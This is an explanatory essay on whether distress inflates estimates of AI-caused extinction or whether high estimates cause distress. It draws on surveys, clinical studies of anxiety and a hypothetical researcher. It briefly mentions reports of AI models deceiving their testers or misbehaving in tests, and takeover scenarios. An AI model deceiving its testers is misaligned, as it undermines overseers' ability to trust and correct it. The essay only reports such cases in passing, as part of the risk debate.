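# Does distress cause high AI catastrophe estimates, or do high estimates cause distress?

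## What are the competing explanations?

Some people who study artificial intelligence think it may cause human extinction, and many of them estimate the probability, nicknamed p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the people with high estimates are also anxious or grieving. Coleman's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) reports that more people are talking to therapists about their fear of AI in general.

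It is an open question why high estimates of AI catastrophe and distress occur in the same people. Distress may raise a person's estimate, or a high estimate may cause distress. Anxious people may also be more likely than others to enter AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such a catastrophe, in which case the two would occur together there without either causing the other.

### One researcher, three histories

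Hanna, a hypothetical researcher at an AI safety organisation, sleeps badly, feels dread on most days and puts the chance of catastrophe at 60%.

The distress-first explanation is that distress raises a person's estimate of the risk. In one version of her history, Hanna met the arguments about AI at university, found them interesting and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%. Years later, her father died and a relationship ended in the same winter. She stopped sleeping and began to dwell on how things go wrong. She saw no new arguments about AI that winter, but the old ones seemed more convincing, and by spring her estimate was 60%.

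The estimate-first explanation is that the forecast comes from reasoning or from other people, and the dread follows. Now suppose that the winter was uneventful and Hanna was calm. She spent it reading technical papers and talking to colleagues whose judgement she trusts, and what she learned raised her estimate from 15% to 60%. The bad nights and the doubts about whether to have children started afterwards.

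Another explanation is selection. Suppose Hanna has been anxious since she was twelve, long before she heard of AI risk. At university, she and a cheerful friend went through the same arguments and both estimated a 60% chance of catastrophe. The friend took a job at a bank, while Hanna, who has never been able to put a worry aside, applied to an AI safety organisation. Neither her anxiety nor her estimate affected the other, but a visitor to the organisation would see them together in Hanna and would not meet the cheerful friend who had reached the same estimate.

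All three Hannas would give the same answers to a questionnaire today.

### What the terms mean

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people could therefore give estimates of 60% and 10% but expect much the same future.

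*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that put nearly this same question to a Harvard audience before and after a talk on AI and extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the paper cites for comparison, found a median of 5%. Some of the gap comes from the wording, since Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and some comes from who chooses to attend such a talk. Hanna's estimate of 60% would be ordinary for that audience, though unusual among the researchers surveyed in 2023.

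Hinton told CNN that people who offer probabilities of AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling". Mood and friends' opinions can influence a gut feeling more easily than a calculation.

Distress covers anxiety, dread, grief and low mood, whatever their source. State anxiety is how anxious a person is now or has been over recent days. *The Effect of Mild Exercise in the Chemotherapy Room*, a study of cancer patients, describes it as a temporary condition that can change quickly with the situation, unlike trait anxiety, which is a stable readiness to become anxious across many situations. Neuroticism is the broader personality trait of feeling negative emotions easily and often. In *Individual differences in emotional reactivity*, Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of personality and emotion and found that people high in neuroticism had more negative feelings,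 reacted more readily to stress and took longer to recover. The bereaved Hanna has high state anxiety but may have ordinary neuroticism, while the Hanna who has worried since childhood probably has high levels of both.

*Does Personality Influence the Quality of Life of Patients with Brain Tumors* summarizes the definition of trait anxiety given by Charles Spielberger, the psychologist who developed the standard questionnaire for it. He defined it as an acquired tendency to see a wide range of situations as threatening even when they are harmless. A finding that people high in trait anxiety see more threat in the world is therefore partly true by definition. To learn something about AI in particular, an investigator would also want to ask about an unrelated danger, such as an asteroid impact, as a control. If anxious people give higher numbers for the asteroid too, their temperament may be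 raising all their risk estimates.

Distress about AI also differs from distress in general. In *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave 3,270 adults in Germany a 21-item questionnaire on AI anxiety and standard measures of anxiety and depressive symptoms. AI anxiety correlated at 0.34 with general anxiety and at 0.32 with depressive symptoms, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. General anxiety accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in AI anxiety (0.34 squared), so many people could fear AI and be otherwise calm. The questionnaire's items include fear of learning to use AI products, of losing jobs to them and of humanlike robots. The item closest to catastrophe describes an AI that gets out of control and malfunctions, and none mentions extinction. An investigator would therefore need to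 ask Hanna specifically about her forecast to learn whether it upsets her.

### The explanations as arrows

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody or something disturbs it. Researchers draw each such relation as an arrow from cause to effect. Hanna's three histories, with two complications, look like this:

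- Distress-first: distress → catastrophe estimate.
- Estimate-first: catastrophe estimate → distress.
- Selection: anxious temperament → working in AI safety.
- Common cause: alarming news → distress, and alarming news → catastrophe estimate.
- Feedback loop: distress → catastrophe estimate → more distress.

Some people inside the community concerned favour the explanation that distress causes high estimates. Valentine, for example, suggests in *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) that old emotional pain may be colouring how some people see AI, while granting that there is a real concern. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) includes a case that illustrates the other explanation, that high estimates cause distress. A younger user described mounting anxiety after encountering expert commentary on AI and extinction, with panic about the future,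 fear for family members and a loss of meaning. This is one person's account, however, and it does not establish how anxious the user already was.

Selection would give the field many people like Hanna, who are anxious and also expect catastrophe, only if both anxiety and high estimates draw people in. High estimates plausibly do, since few people take a job preventing something they think will not happen.

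The same news could cause both distress and higher estimates. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post drew over 110 million views and describes an "online panic". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Someone who read all this might have become distressed and raised their estimate without either change causing the other.

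Temperament could also cause both distress and high estimates. Booth and Sharma (2021) report in *Biased probability estimates in trait anxiety and trait depression* that people high in trait anxiety overestimate the probability of negative events. A lifelong worrier might therefore be more distressed than other people and give a higher estimate, and relieving their current anxiety would not change that estimate.

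Temperament cannot explain everything, however. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives figures for Americans who are concerned that AI will end humanity. Among liberals the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. It is hard to believe that liberals became so much more neurotic in three years. Politics, or what each side reads and hears, probably did more. (The question was about concern, which need not track probability closely.)

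In a feedback loop, distress and high estimates increase each other. For example, Hanna puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60% and can't sleep. She reads frightening posts at three in the morning, raises her estimate to 65%, and sleeps even worse. Standard causal diagrams don't allow loops, so a researcher has to draw this one with dates, such as distress in March → estimate in April → distress in May. Once the loop is running, which came first matters much less, because an increase in either distress or the estimate would keep it going.

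More than one of these explanations can be true. Reading might have taken Hanna from 15% to 50%, a bad spring might have added the last ten points, and she might lose an hour of sleep a night because of the resulting 60% estimate. It is therefore useful to ask how large each effect is, which requires a scale. Percentage points are a poor scale for small probabilities. Researchers who model distorted probability judgements, as in *Dissecting Bayes*, often use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, or log-odds of about −2.9. Moving from 5% to 10% more than doubles the odds, while moving from 50% to 55% raises them by about a fifth, so the first is a much larger change in log-odds even though both are five percentage points.

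### Why one survey cannot tell them apart

Suppose an investigator surveys 500 people once and finds that the more anxious ones give higher catastrophe estimates. Every explanation in the list could contribute to that result, and the correlation can't show which way the causation runs because it is the same in both directions. A cause has to come before its effect, and Bashir and colleagues point out that measuring the same people repeatedly is a better way to establish the order of events. Asking people to remember which came first is a weak substitute, because their current mood can affect their memory.

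Statistical adjustment does not solve this problem. An investigator could, for example, compare only people with equal neuroticism, but would first have to assume that neuroticism is a common cause of distress and high estimates. The data alone cannot prove that assumption, and adjusting for the wrong variable can create a correlation that was not there before.

The choice of whom to survey can do the same. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues explain in *Collider scope* (2017) that studying only people who got into some group can create a correlation, hide one or reverse it, which is called selection bias. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits applicants for academic or sporting ability. Its better athletes will tend to be weaker scholars, even if there is no such pattern among the applicants. The same may happen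 in AI safety if some people enter the field because they are worriers and others because they find the arguments strong. Members would then have higher anxiety and higher catastrophe estimates than the public, but among members the two might be unrelated or even negatively correlated.

Surveying the same people twice helps, but it may not show which change caused the other. *The relationship between risk perception, anxiety and paranoia* reports that anxiety and the perceived likelihood of bad events both fell over three months in a community sample. Lower anxiety may have led people to expect fewer bad events, the reverse may have happened, or something else may have caused both changes. Only 296 of the original 455 participants answered the second survey, so selection is again a possible explanation.

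Kestin and Soares could be surer of the timing, since they knew what had happened between their two surveys. The audience's mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. This is fairly good evidence that hearing a case for catastrophe can raise estimates, at least among people who chose to attend and who answered straight afterwards, when some may have felt pressure to agree. But Kestin and Soares did not measure mood, so the talk may have persuaded people directly or raised their estimates by frightening them. People with little previous exposure to the arguments moved by 12 points on average and people with a great deal moved by 3, which looks like learning, but newcomers also had more to be frightened by.

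### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

None of this bears directly on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Valentine's post appeared, pointed out that terror can be present or absent whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Showing that Hanna's estimate came from a terrible winter would not show that it is too high.

People also make the opposite mistake of treating strong arguments for catastrophe as proof that those arguments are why Hanna believes in it. Her 60% estimate could come mostly from grief even if she has read excellent arguments.

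How Hanna reached her estimate matters to someone deciding how far to rely on it. If she got to 60% by reading, her number carries some information about what she read, and a listener without time to read it all can reasonably rely on her. If she got there because she had a bad winter, the listener should give her number less weight and go back to the arguments. Discounting her number removes one reason to believe in catastrophe, but it isn't a reason to think AI is safe.

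## Do anxious people give higher estimates?

There appears to be no published study of how closely distress is related to numerical estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, either in the public or among AI safety researchers. In surveys of the public, people who are more anxious or neurotic tend to fear AI more and like it less, but the correlations are weak, mostly around 0.2, and fearing or disliking AI is different from thinking catastrophe is likely.

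### Personality and attitudes to AI

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, studied how many Americans hold extremely negative views of AI and which traits go with those views. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they recruited 402 US residents through the website Prolific in June 2023. They randomly assigned some participants to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering questionnaires on personality, loneliness, self-esteem, sociability and views of AI. The rest went straight to the questionnaires. The personality test has only ten questions for five traits, so its measure of neuroticism is rough.

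Participants with higher neuroticism or more loneliness had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Those who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more familiar with technology had more favourable views. The study's abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", so a typical neurotic participant may have been less enthusiastic about AI than others without expecting a takeover.

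In July 2023, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues surveyed 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine for *From Locus of Control to Fear* (2026). They measured fear of robots and AI, and intolerance of uncertainty, which is the tendency to find unclear or unpredictable situations hard to bear. Fear of robots and AI correlated with both parts of intolerance of uncertainty, at 0.24 with prospective anxiety (a preoccupation with what is coming and how to prepare for it) and at 0.20 with inhibitory anxiety (freezing when things are unclear). A correlation of 0.24 means that, of two participants picked at random, the one with more prospective anxiety would also be more afraid of robots and AI about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no relation.

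Participants whose prospective anxiety was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.7 points higher on fear of AI, on average. (Standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The gap between the Lebanese and Saudi averages was larger, at 1.15 points. These figures may not hold for other groups, because participants passed the survey link to one another, their average age was 21, and three-quarters were women.

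Results elsewhere are similar or weaker. In Germany and China, neuroticism was the only Big Five personality trait consistently associated with negative attitudes to AI, and the effects were small. In an English-language online survey of 351 adults, a tendency to sadness accounted for 3.7% of the variation in negative attitudes to AI, a correlation of about 0.19. The survey measured these attitudes with three statements, and sadness was most closely linked to agreement that AI will destroy humankind. That statement is closer to a catastrophe estimate than anything in the other trait surveys, although participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 rather than estimating a probability.

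Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, also predicted that neurotic people would view AI more negatively. But the predictors they highlight from their study of 298 people are agreeableness and younger age, which went with positive attitudes, and a readiness to believe conspiracy theories, which went with negative ones. This counts only slightly against a link with neuroticism, because a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.1 more often than not.

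The largest correlation is the 0.34 that Hajek and colleagues found in Germany between general anxiety and AI anxiety. It may be larger partly because both questionnaires asked people how anxious they were, and someone who readily reports anxiety on one will tend to report it on the other.

### Fear of AI is not a forecast

Someone who is terrified of flying may fully accept that the plane will land safely. Similarly, one person may dread an AI takeover that they think has a 2% chance of happening, while another puts the chance at 40% and sleeps well. The first person would score higher on a questionnaire about fear but lower on one about probability.

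Whether people agree with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world" depends on both how much they worry and how likely they think a takeover is. They can disagree because they think a takeover is unlikely, or because they expect one but don't worry about it. Neurotic people worry more about most things, so they would probably agree more often even if their catastrophe estimates were the same as everyone else's. Kerbage and colleagues' measure has a similar limitation. It measures how afraid people are of, for example, robots that make their own decisions, and a person can be afraid of those without expecting them to kill anyone.

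Some measures of AI anxiety also include beliefs about AI. In the psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) divides AI anxiety into five kinds. One is existential and catastrophic anxiety, which Jo says stems from the perception that AI could threaten human survival. If a questionnaire tested for this kind by asking people whether they think AI could threaten human survival, a calm researcher who thinks so would score as more anxious. The scores would then correlate with catastrophe estimates even if people's moods and forecasts were unrelated. To avoid this, an investigator would have to measure distress with questions that do not mention AI, such as how often a person has felt on edge in the past two weeks.

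Researchers can also make the opposite error and count general distress as distress about AI. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia with a standard questionnaire on existential anxiety. Its items include "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." They added only a phrase about recent AI development before each item. By their count, 96% of participants had a fear of death connected with AI. Yet 48% had said in the same survey that they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT, so many were probably describing how they felt about death in general. Alkhalifah and colleagues also excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental health condition. This removed many of the most anxious people, which would tend to weaken any correlation between distress and beliefs about AI.

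Concern about catastrophe is also hard to separate from concern about AI in general. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 US adults that the organisation Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible problems, including low-quality AI content, job losses, weaponised drones and superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything). Every pair of concerns correlated positively, at 0.48 on average, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. People who worry about superintelligence tend to worry about deepfakes and plagiarism too. If anxious people gave higher ratings on superintelligence, that would not show that they thought extinction more likely, because they might be uneasy about AI in general or tend to choose high ratings.

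### Surveys that asked for a number

Researchers can easily ask people for a probability. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) reports a survey of engineering students that defined P(doom) as the probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI and asked for their estimates from 0 to 100. Of the 862 students who rated how important it was to consider P(doom), 664 also gave an estimate, and their answers split sharply between low and high. Students with low and high estimates differed in socioeconomic status, but estimates did not correlate significantly with gender, department or type of degree.

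The analysis covered demographic and academic background but not mood. A short anxiety questionnaire would have been enough to measure the correlation between anxiety and the estimates, since with 664 people the margin of error is only about 0.08 either way.

The gender result weakly suggests that fear of AI can differ between groups without a matching difference in catastrophe estimates. Women were more afraid of AI than men in Kerbage and colleagues' sample and more concerned about it in Clearer Thinking's, so if estimates simply followed fear, female engineering students should have given higher ones than male students. But the gender difference in fear was small (about 0.15 standard deviations in the Arab sample), and a survey of 664 students could easily miss a gap of that size. Women who choose engineering may also differ from other women in how they feel about technology.

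Studies of experts have mostly looked for other explanations of high and low estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, surveyed 111 AI experts and examined their familiarity with the main concepts of AI safety. An earlier survey, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. It had only two questions, both about the size of the risk, so it cannot show whether the more distressed respondents gave higher estimates. Even if it had measured distress, 44 people would have been too few. A correlation of 0.2 between distress and estimates would have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.47, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one.

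AE Studio has surveyed the personalities of people in AI safety, and Spencer Greenberg has surveyed their psychological difficulties, but these surveys are mainly evidence about who enters the field and how they fare in it. The correlation between distress and catastrophe estimates among AI safety researchers is unknown.

Figures for the public are a poor substitute for figures for researchers. Many people have never considered the arguments for catastrophe, so they may have little basis for answering a survey question about AI takeover except how the idea makes them feel. Mood might matter less for researchers who have spent years on the arguments. It might also matter more, because they think about catastrophe every working day and a bad mood has many more chances to affect their judgement. Selection into the field could also weaken or reverse a correlation that exists in the general population.

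The best existing data may come from reader surveys by two online communities with a strong interest in AI risk. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, publishes most of the answers to his annual survey for anyone to download. *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981 respondents, and *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975, about 5,500 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. Alexander's summary of the 2025 results does not compare readers' anxiety with their views on AI catastrophe.

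Outsiders have used these surveys for similar purposes before. The 2020 survey for Scott Alexander's previous blog, Slate Star Codex, had 8,043 respondents and asked about clinical anxiety and depression. *SSC Survey Results 2020* records that Philippe Lemoine used the public data to analyze how readers' politics related to their mental health and posted the analysis on Twitter, and that Alexander published caveats about the result. If one year's file contains both an anxiety question and a question about AI catastrophe, 5,500 answers would be enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.03. But that correlation would only describe blog readers who chose to take a long survey. A question about diagnosed disorders would also miss anxious people who have never seen a doctor about it.

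The LessWrong community's surveys are smaller and less suitable. The 2023 survey had 558 responses. Its probability questions included one on global catastrophic risk in general, which covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, but none on AI catastrophe alone. An analysis of the 2016 survey covered mental health. No published analysis appears to relate LessWrong readers' distress to their estimates of AI catastrophe.

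### What a correlation of 0.2 would amount to

Suppose that distress and catastrophe estimates correlate at 0.2, about as strongly as the trait studies suggest for fear of AI, and that estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If the median estimate is 5% and log-odds follow a bell curve, that standard deviation puts about two-thirds of people's estimates between 0.7% and 28%, a wide but not absurd range.

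We would then expect a person one standard deviation above average in distress to give an estimate 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 higher in log-odds. If a person with average distress estimates 5% (log-odds of −2.94), that person would estimate 7.3% (log-odds of −2.54). Someone two standard deviations above average would estimate 10.5%.

Going from 5% to 50% is an increase of 2.94 in log-odds. With an effect of this size, that would take more than seven standard deviations of distress, and practically nobody is that far from the average. So even if the whole correlation came from distress raising estimates, it would not raise anyone's estimate from 5% to 50%. Distress would explain 4% of the variation in estimates (0.2 squared), and other things, such as what people have read and whom they trust, would explain the other 96%.

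The true correlation could be higher than the one measured in the surveys, because imprecise questionnaires make correlations look weaker. Kerbage and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.77 for their measure of fear and 0.81 for prospective anxiety, where 1 would mean no random error. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which raises 0.24 to about 0.30. But overlap between the questions makes correlations look too strong. If the correlation were 0.34, the highest reported, one standard deviation more distress would move an estimate from 5% to 9.4%, and three would move it to 29%. The shift to 29% is substantial, but it requires an extremely distressed person, and the 0.34 correlation is with AI anxiety rather than catastrophe estimates.

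Hanna's estimate rose from 15% to 60% over a terrible winter, a change of 2.1 in log-odds. At 0.4 per standard deviation of distress, her distress would have had to increase by more than five standard deviations to account for this. Her story is still possible, because a correlation across people describes an average, and grief might affect her judgement far more than most people's. A correlation can also hide a larger effect if something else offsets it. For example, experience in the field might make people calmer while raising their estimates. But if many people's estimates rose as Hanna's did whenever they became distressed, and nothing offset this, surveys should find a much stronger correlation than 0.2.

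A weak correlation can still be visible at the extremes. Under the same assumptions, with a median estimate of 5%, about 10% of people one standard deviation above average in distress would put the chance of catastrophe over 50%, compared with about 4% of people one standard deviation below average. As a group, people who gave estimates over 50% would be about 0.4 standard deviations more distressed than the average person. Someone who knew many of them might well notice this, and might conclude that distress and high estimates are much more closely linked than they are.

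## Can lasting distress raise a catastrophe estimate?

Lasting anxiety probably raises some people's estimates, although no study appears to have tested this on AI catastrophe. Anxious patients overestimate the chance of many bad events, but mostly events that would happen to them personally. It is unclear whether they judge the risk of human extinction the same way.

### Valentine's account

The main proponent of the distress-first explanation is Valentine, who co-founded CFAR, an organisation that teaches people to reason better, in 2012. He left in 2018, and in 2020 he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". He has made his case in two LessWrong posts. In the first, written in 2022 for readers who were suffering, he told those who felt stressed about AI that they were hallucinating. In the second, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he offers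 a similar account that he finds plausible but isn't sure of.

If this account is true of Hanna, something hurt her before she could talk (Valentine's example is a mother who wouldn't hold her baby). She doesn't remember it, but the pain remains, and she has learned to keep her attention off it. When she does feel some of it, she mistakes it for a feeling about the world, and she needs something frightening enough to explain it. An unpaid tax bill isn't frightening enough, so she settles on AI risk when she hears about it at university.

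Next Hanna collects arguments. She is clever, so she finds good ones, and whenever the dread comes back she returns to them instead of asking where it came from. Then she meets other people doing the same. They tell each other how bad things are, which feels a little like being heard. But nobody comforts her about the original hurt, because nobody knows about it. The relief wears off, and she has to describe the danger more strongly next time. The group's sense of doom therefore keeps growing, whatever is happening in AI.

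Simpler versions of this explanation don't involve an injured infant. Valentine's father thinks people who can't face their own deaths turn plausible problems into the end of the world, and he remembers earlier scares about unbreathable air, overpopulation and the year 2000. A commenter on the 2022 post described two acquaintances who were in despair about the environment. The commenter thought they simply had an anxiety problem and had settled on the state of the planet to explain why they felt terrible when their lives were going well. The commenter's version is the easiest to connect with clinical research because it requires only an anxious person looking for an explanation of the feeling.

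Much of Valentine's account concerns terror and preoccupation rather than probability. In 2022 he acknowledged that the reasoning about AI might be perfectly correct. In his later *Consider chilling out in 2028*, he suggests that people in this state of terror and preoccupation may not see the problem objectively, and that it is probably less dire than it always seems to them. Only this later claim explains high estimates as a result of distress.

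### What the critics said

Several readers replied that they had no such fear. One wrote that their inner experience was "not even a little" like the one in the 2022 post, and that they still thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Under the 2025 post, a reader who works 50 to 70 hours a week said their mood was not especially dour and their past bouts of depression had more to do with where they were working than how soon they expected advanced AI. These replies refute the claim that everyone who expects catastrophe is acting out an old hurt, but they don't show how many people are.

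Valentine could answer that the calm readers have hidden their pain from themselves, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against him. One commenter complained that the same argument works against anything anyone cares about. Someone could tell a Red Sox fan that he is addicted to the suffering, and dismiss any disagreement as a symptom of the addiction. The 2022 post is open to this objection because Valentine attributes the reader's wish for an answer about the real AI problem to the addiction. By 2025 he had conceded much of the point, writing that a community without this problem might find that hard to prove, and that people who are confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore his idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction".

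He did propose checking in January 2028. If the situation then feels much as it did in mid-2025, with doom still just around the corner, he thinks people should consider whether emotion is driving the forecasts. In reply, one person pointed out that most people with short forecasts expect the critical period to come later, perhaps between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly contradict them. Another noted that slow progress would be little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be once it exists. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2025, so if people are more alarmed in 2028, the advances may be the reason.

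Another critic found it implausible that so many accomplished researchers had reached similar conclusions because of childhood trauma, especially trauma that distorts their judgement about AI but not about subjects where they can check their answers. This is a strong objection to trauma as an explanation for the whole field's views, but a weaker one to the idea that emotion shifts individual estimates. A researcher may discover a mistake in an experiment within a week, but nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction. If fear does distort judgement, we should expect the distortion to last longest on questions like this, where nothing corrects it.

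Many of the critics accepted a milder claim, that some people feel strongly about AI for reasons unrelated to AI and that fear affects how some of them think. One reader said the 2022 post described how they used to operate and that its advice would have helped them tremendously. This reader had since changed but still thought AI might kill everyone, so calming down doesn't necessarily remove the belief. The reader didn't say whether their probability estimate had changed.

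A rival psychological explanation is that pessimism is convenient, because believing the world is ending gives someone an excuse not to do the dishes or deal with larger problems such as a bad job. One commenter thought this might be true of some individuals but doubted that it could explain why the field exists. If Valentine is right that people hold high estimates because of old pain, those people should be more distressed. Under the excuse theory, they should neglect everyday problems, and their estimates might make them feel better, which would weaken the correlation between distress and estimates.

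### How chronic anxiety could change a probability

Whatever made Hanna anxious, anxiety could raise her estimate in several ways. One is through attention, because anxious people notice threats more quickly. If Hanna scrolls through forty posts about AI, the one she stops at will probably be about a model that deceived its testers.

Lasting distress can also raise an estimate by changing how a person interprets news. A lot of news about AI is ambiguous. When a company reports that its model misbehaved in a test, that may be a sign that the models are dangerous or that the tests work. Suppose Hanna reads twenty such reports in a year, each of which, on balance, should leave her estimate unchanged. Her anxiety makes her read each one as slightly bad news, which multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 1.1. Neither she nor anyone else would notice an error that small, but twenty of them multiply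 her odds by 6.7 and raise her estimate from 15% to 54%.

Distress can also raise an estimate through memory. People tend to judge an event as more likely when examples come to mind easily (the availability heuristic). In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, Butler and Mathews (1987) cite experiments in which people who had imagined an event later rated it as more probable. Hanna has imagined an AI takeover hundreds of times, usually at night. She has spent almost no time imagining a future in which governments and companies muddle through, because that future doesn't worry her. Butler and Mathews also suggest that people high in trait anxiety have more threatening material in memory and stronger connections within it, so that one worry brings up others.

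But people can rehearse catastrophe scenarios without being distressed. A cheerful researcher who writes takeover scenarios for a living will also find them easy to recall. Butler and Mathews recognised a similar problem in their study of students facing an examination. The students might have expected to fail because they were thinking about examinations all day, rather than because they were anxious.

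Anxiety could also affect when Hanna stops working on her estimate. People often use their feelings as a shortcut when a question is hard. *What's the Risk?* (Hengen and Alpers, 2019) discusses this habit, which is called the affect heuristic. If an estimate of 60% matches how Hanna feels, she may settle on it. An estimate of 5% would feel wrong, so she would go back to look for what she had missed. This route is more speculative than the others.

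Whether her estimate falls when she recovers should depend on the route. If frightening scenarios come to mind easily only while she is anxious, her estimate should fall as she calms down. If she has spent a year misreading the news, her estimate may stay high, because she will still remember her conclusions after she has forgotten her mood when she reached them.

### What anxious people overestimate

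The research on anxious patients goes back to a 1983 study in which Butler and Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and healthy people to rate the chances of good and bad events, both for themselves and for someone else. Both groups of patients thought the bad events more likely than the healthy people did. The patients also gave higher ratings for themselves than for others, while the healthy people gave similar ratings for both.

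The 1987 study followed 57 Oxford students, 31 of whom had a major examination in four weeks. By the day before it, those students' average state anxiety had risen from 37 to 49 on a scale from 20 to 80, while the other students' had hardly changed. Their ratings of bad events also rose relative to those of the other students. This included events unrelated to the examination and events that would happen to someone else. Twenty of them answered again a week after the examination, and both their anxiety and their ratings of bad events had fallen. Students who were anxious by temperament showed a narrower pattern. They gave bad events higher ratings and good events lower ones when the events concerned themselves, but for other people their ratings were close to everyone else's. (Moods that experimenters induce for a few minutes, for instance with a newspaper story about a death, can raise estimates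 of many unrelated risks, but Hanna's distress has lasted for months.)

The most relevant clinical study is about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the condition that can follow an assault, a serious accident or some other terrifying event. White, McManus and Ehlers (2008), in *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, asked 43 patients with PTSD, 29 patients with other anxiety disorders and 35 non-patients how likely various events were in the near future, from 0 ("not at all likely") to 100 ("almost sure"). These were the average ratings:

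| Type of event | PTSD patients | Other anxious patients | Non-patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traumas, such as being mugged | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| Other bad life events, such as a friend's death | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad world events, such as a famine abroad | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| Daily hassles, such as getting caught in the rain | 41 | 40 | 45 |

Patients with PTSD rated traumas about twice as likely as non-patients did, and they gave the highest ratings to the kind of trauma they had been through. This was the only clear difference in the table. For world events, patients with PTSD and non-patients gave almost the same average rating. Because the groups were small, the true difference could still be about ten points in either direction, so the study makes a large effect on world events unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. Some of the difference for traumas may also reflect a real difference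 in risk, since some people who have suffered one assault may be more likely to suffer another.

If we treat the ratings as probabilities, going from 17% to 33% is an increase of about 0.9 in log-odds. The same increase would take Hanna's estimate from 15% to 30%, which is a serious distortion. But her estimate rose to 60%, an increase of 2.1, so an effect as large as PTSD's effect on estimates of personal trauma would explain less than half of the change.

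Other studies mostly find that people overestimate dangers related to their own fear. According to *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia*, Öst and Csatlos found that people with claustrophobia gave higher probabilities than other people for bad events connected with enclosed spaces, but not for unrelated bad events. White and colleagues cite similar results for social phobia. But patients with acute stress disorder, which occurs in the first month after a trauma, overestimated a wide range of dangers, and patients with panic disorder may do so too. *Obsessive Beliefs in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* describes overestimation of threat as relevant to many anxiety-based disorders, but each patient could still overestimate only a narrow range of threats.

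Anxiety may also matter more than low mood. In *Why Reassurance Fails in Patients with Unexplained Symptoms*, the more anxious people were about their health, the more they overestimated the probability of medical explanations, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation with depression was 0.12 and could easily have been chance. But depressed patients in the 1983 study overestimated the probability of bad events, so the evidence is mixed. Still, if Hanna's bereavement has left her sad but not anxious, there is less reason to think it has changed her estimate.

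### Is extinction a personal danger?

It is unclear how these results apply to AI catastrophe. Like a famine abroad, it is a large and rather abstract event that people mostly read about, but it would also kill the person making the estimate and their family. The PTSD results suggest that anxious people would overestimate its probability little or not at all if they think of it as a world event. They may overestimate it more if they picture their own children dying, since that is closer to a personal threat such as being mugged.

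Researchers could test this by asking people how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2050 and how likely it is to kill them personally by 2050. The second probability should be at least as high as the first for anyone who would otherwise be alive then. If anxiety mainly distorts judgements about personal danger, anxious people should give unusually high answers to the second question but ordinary answers to the first.

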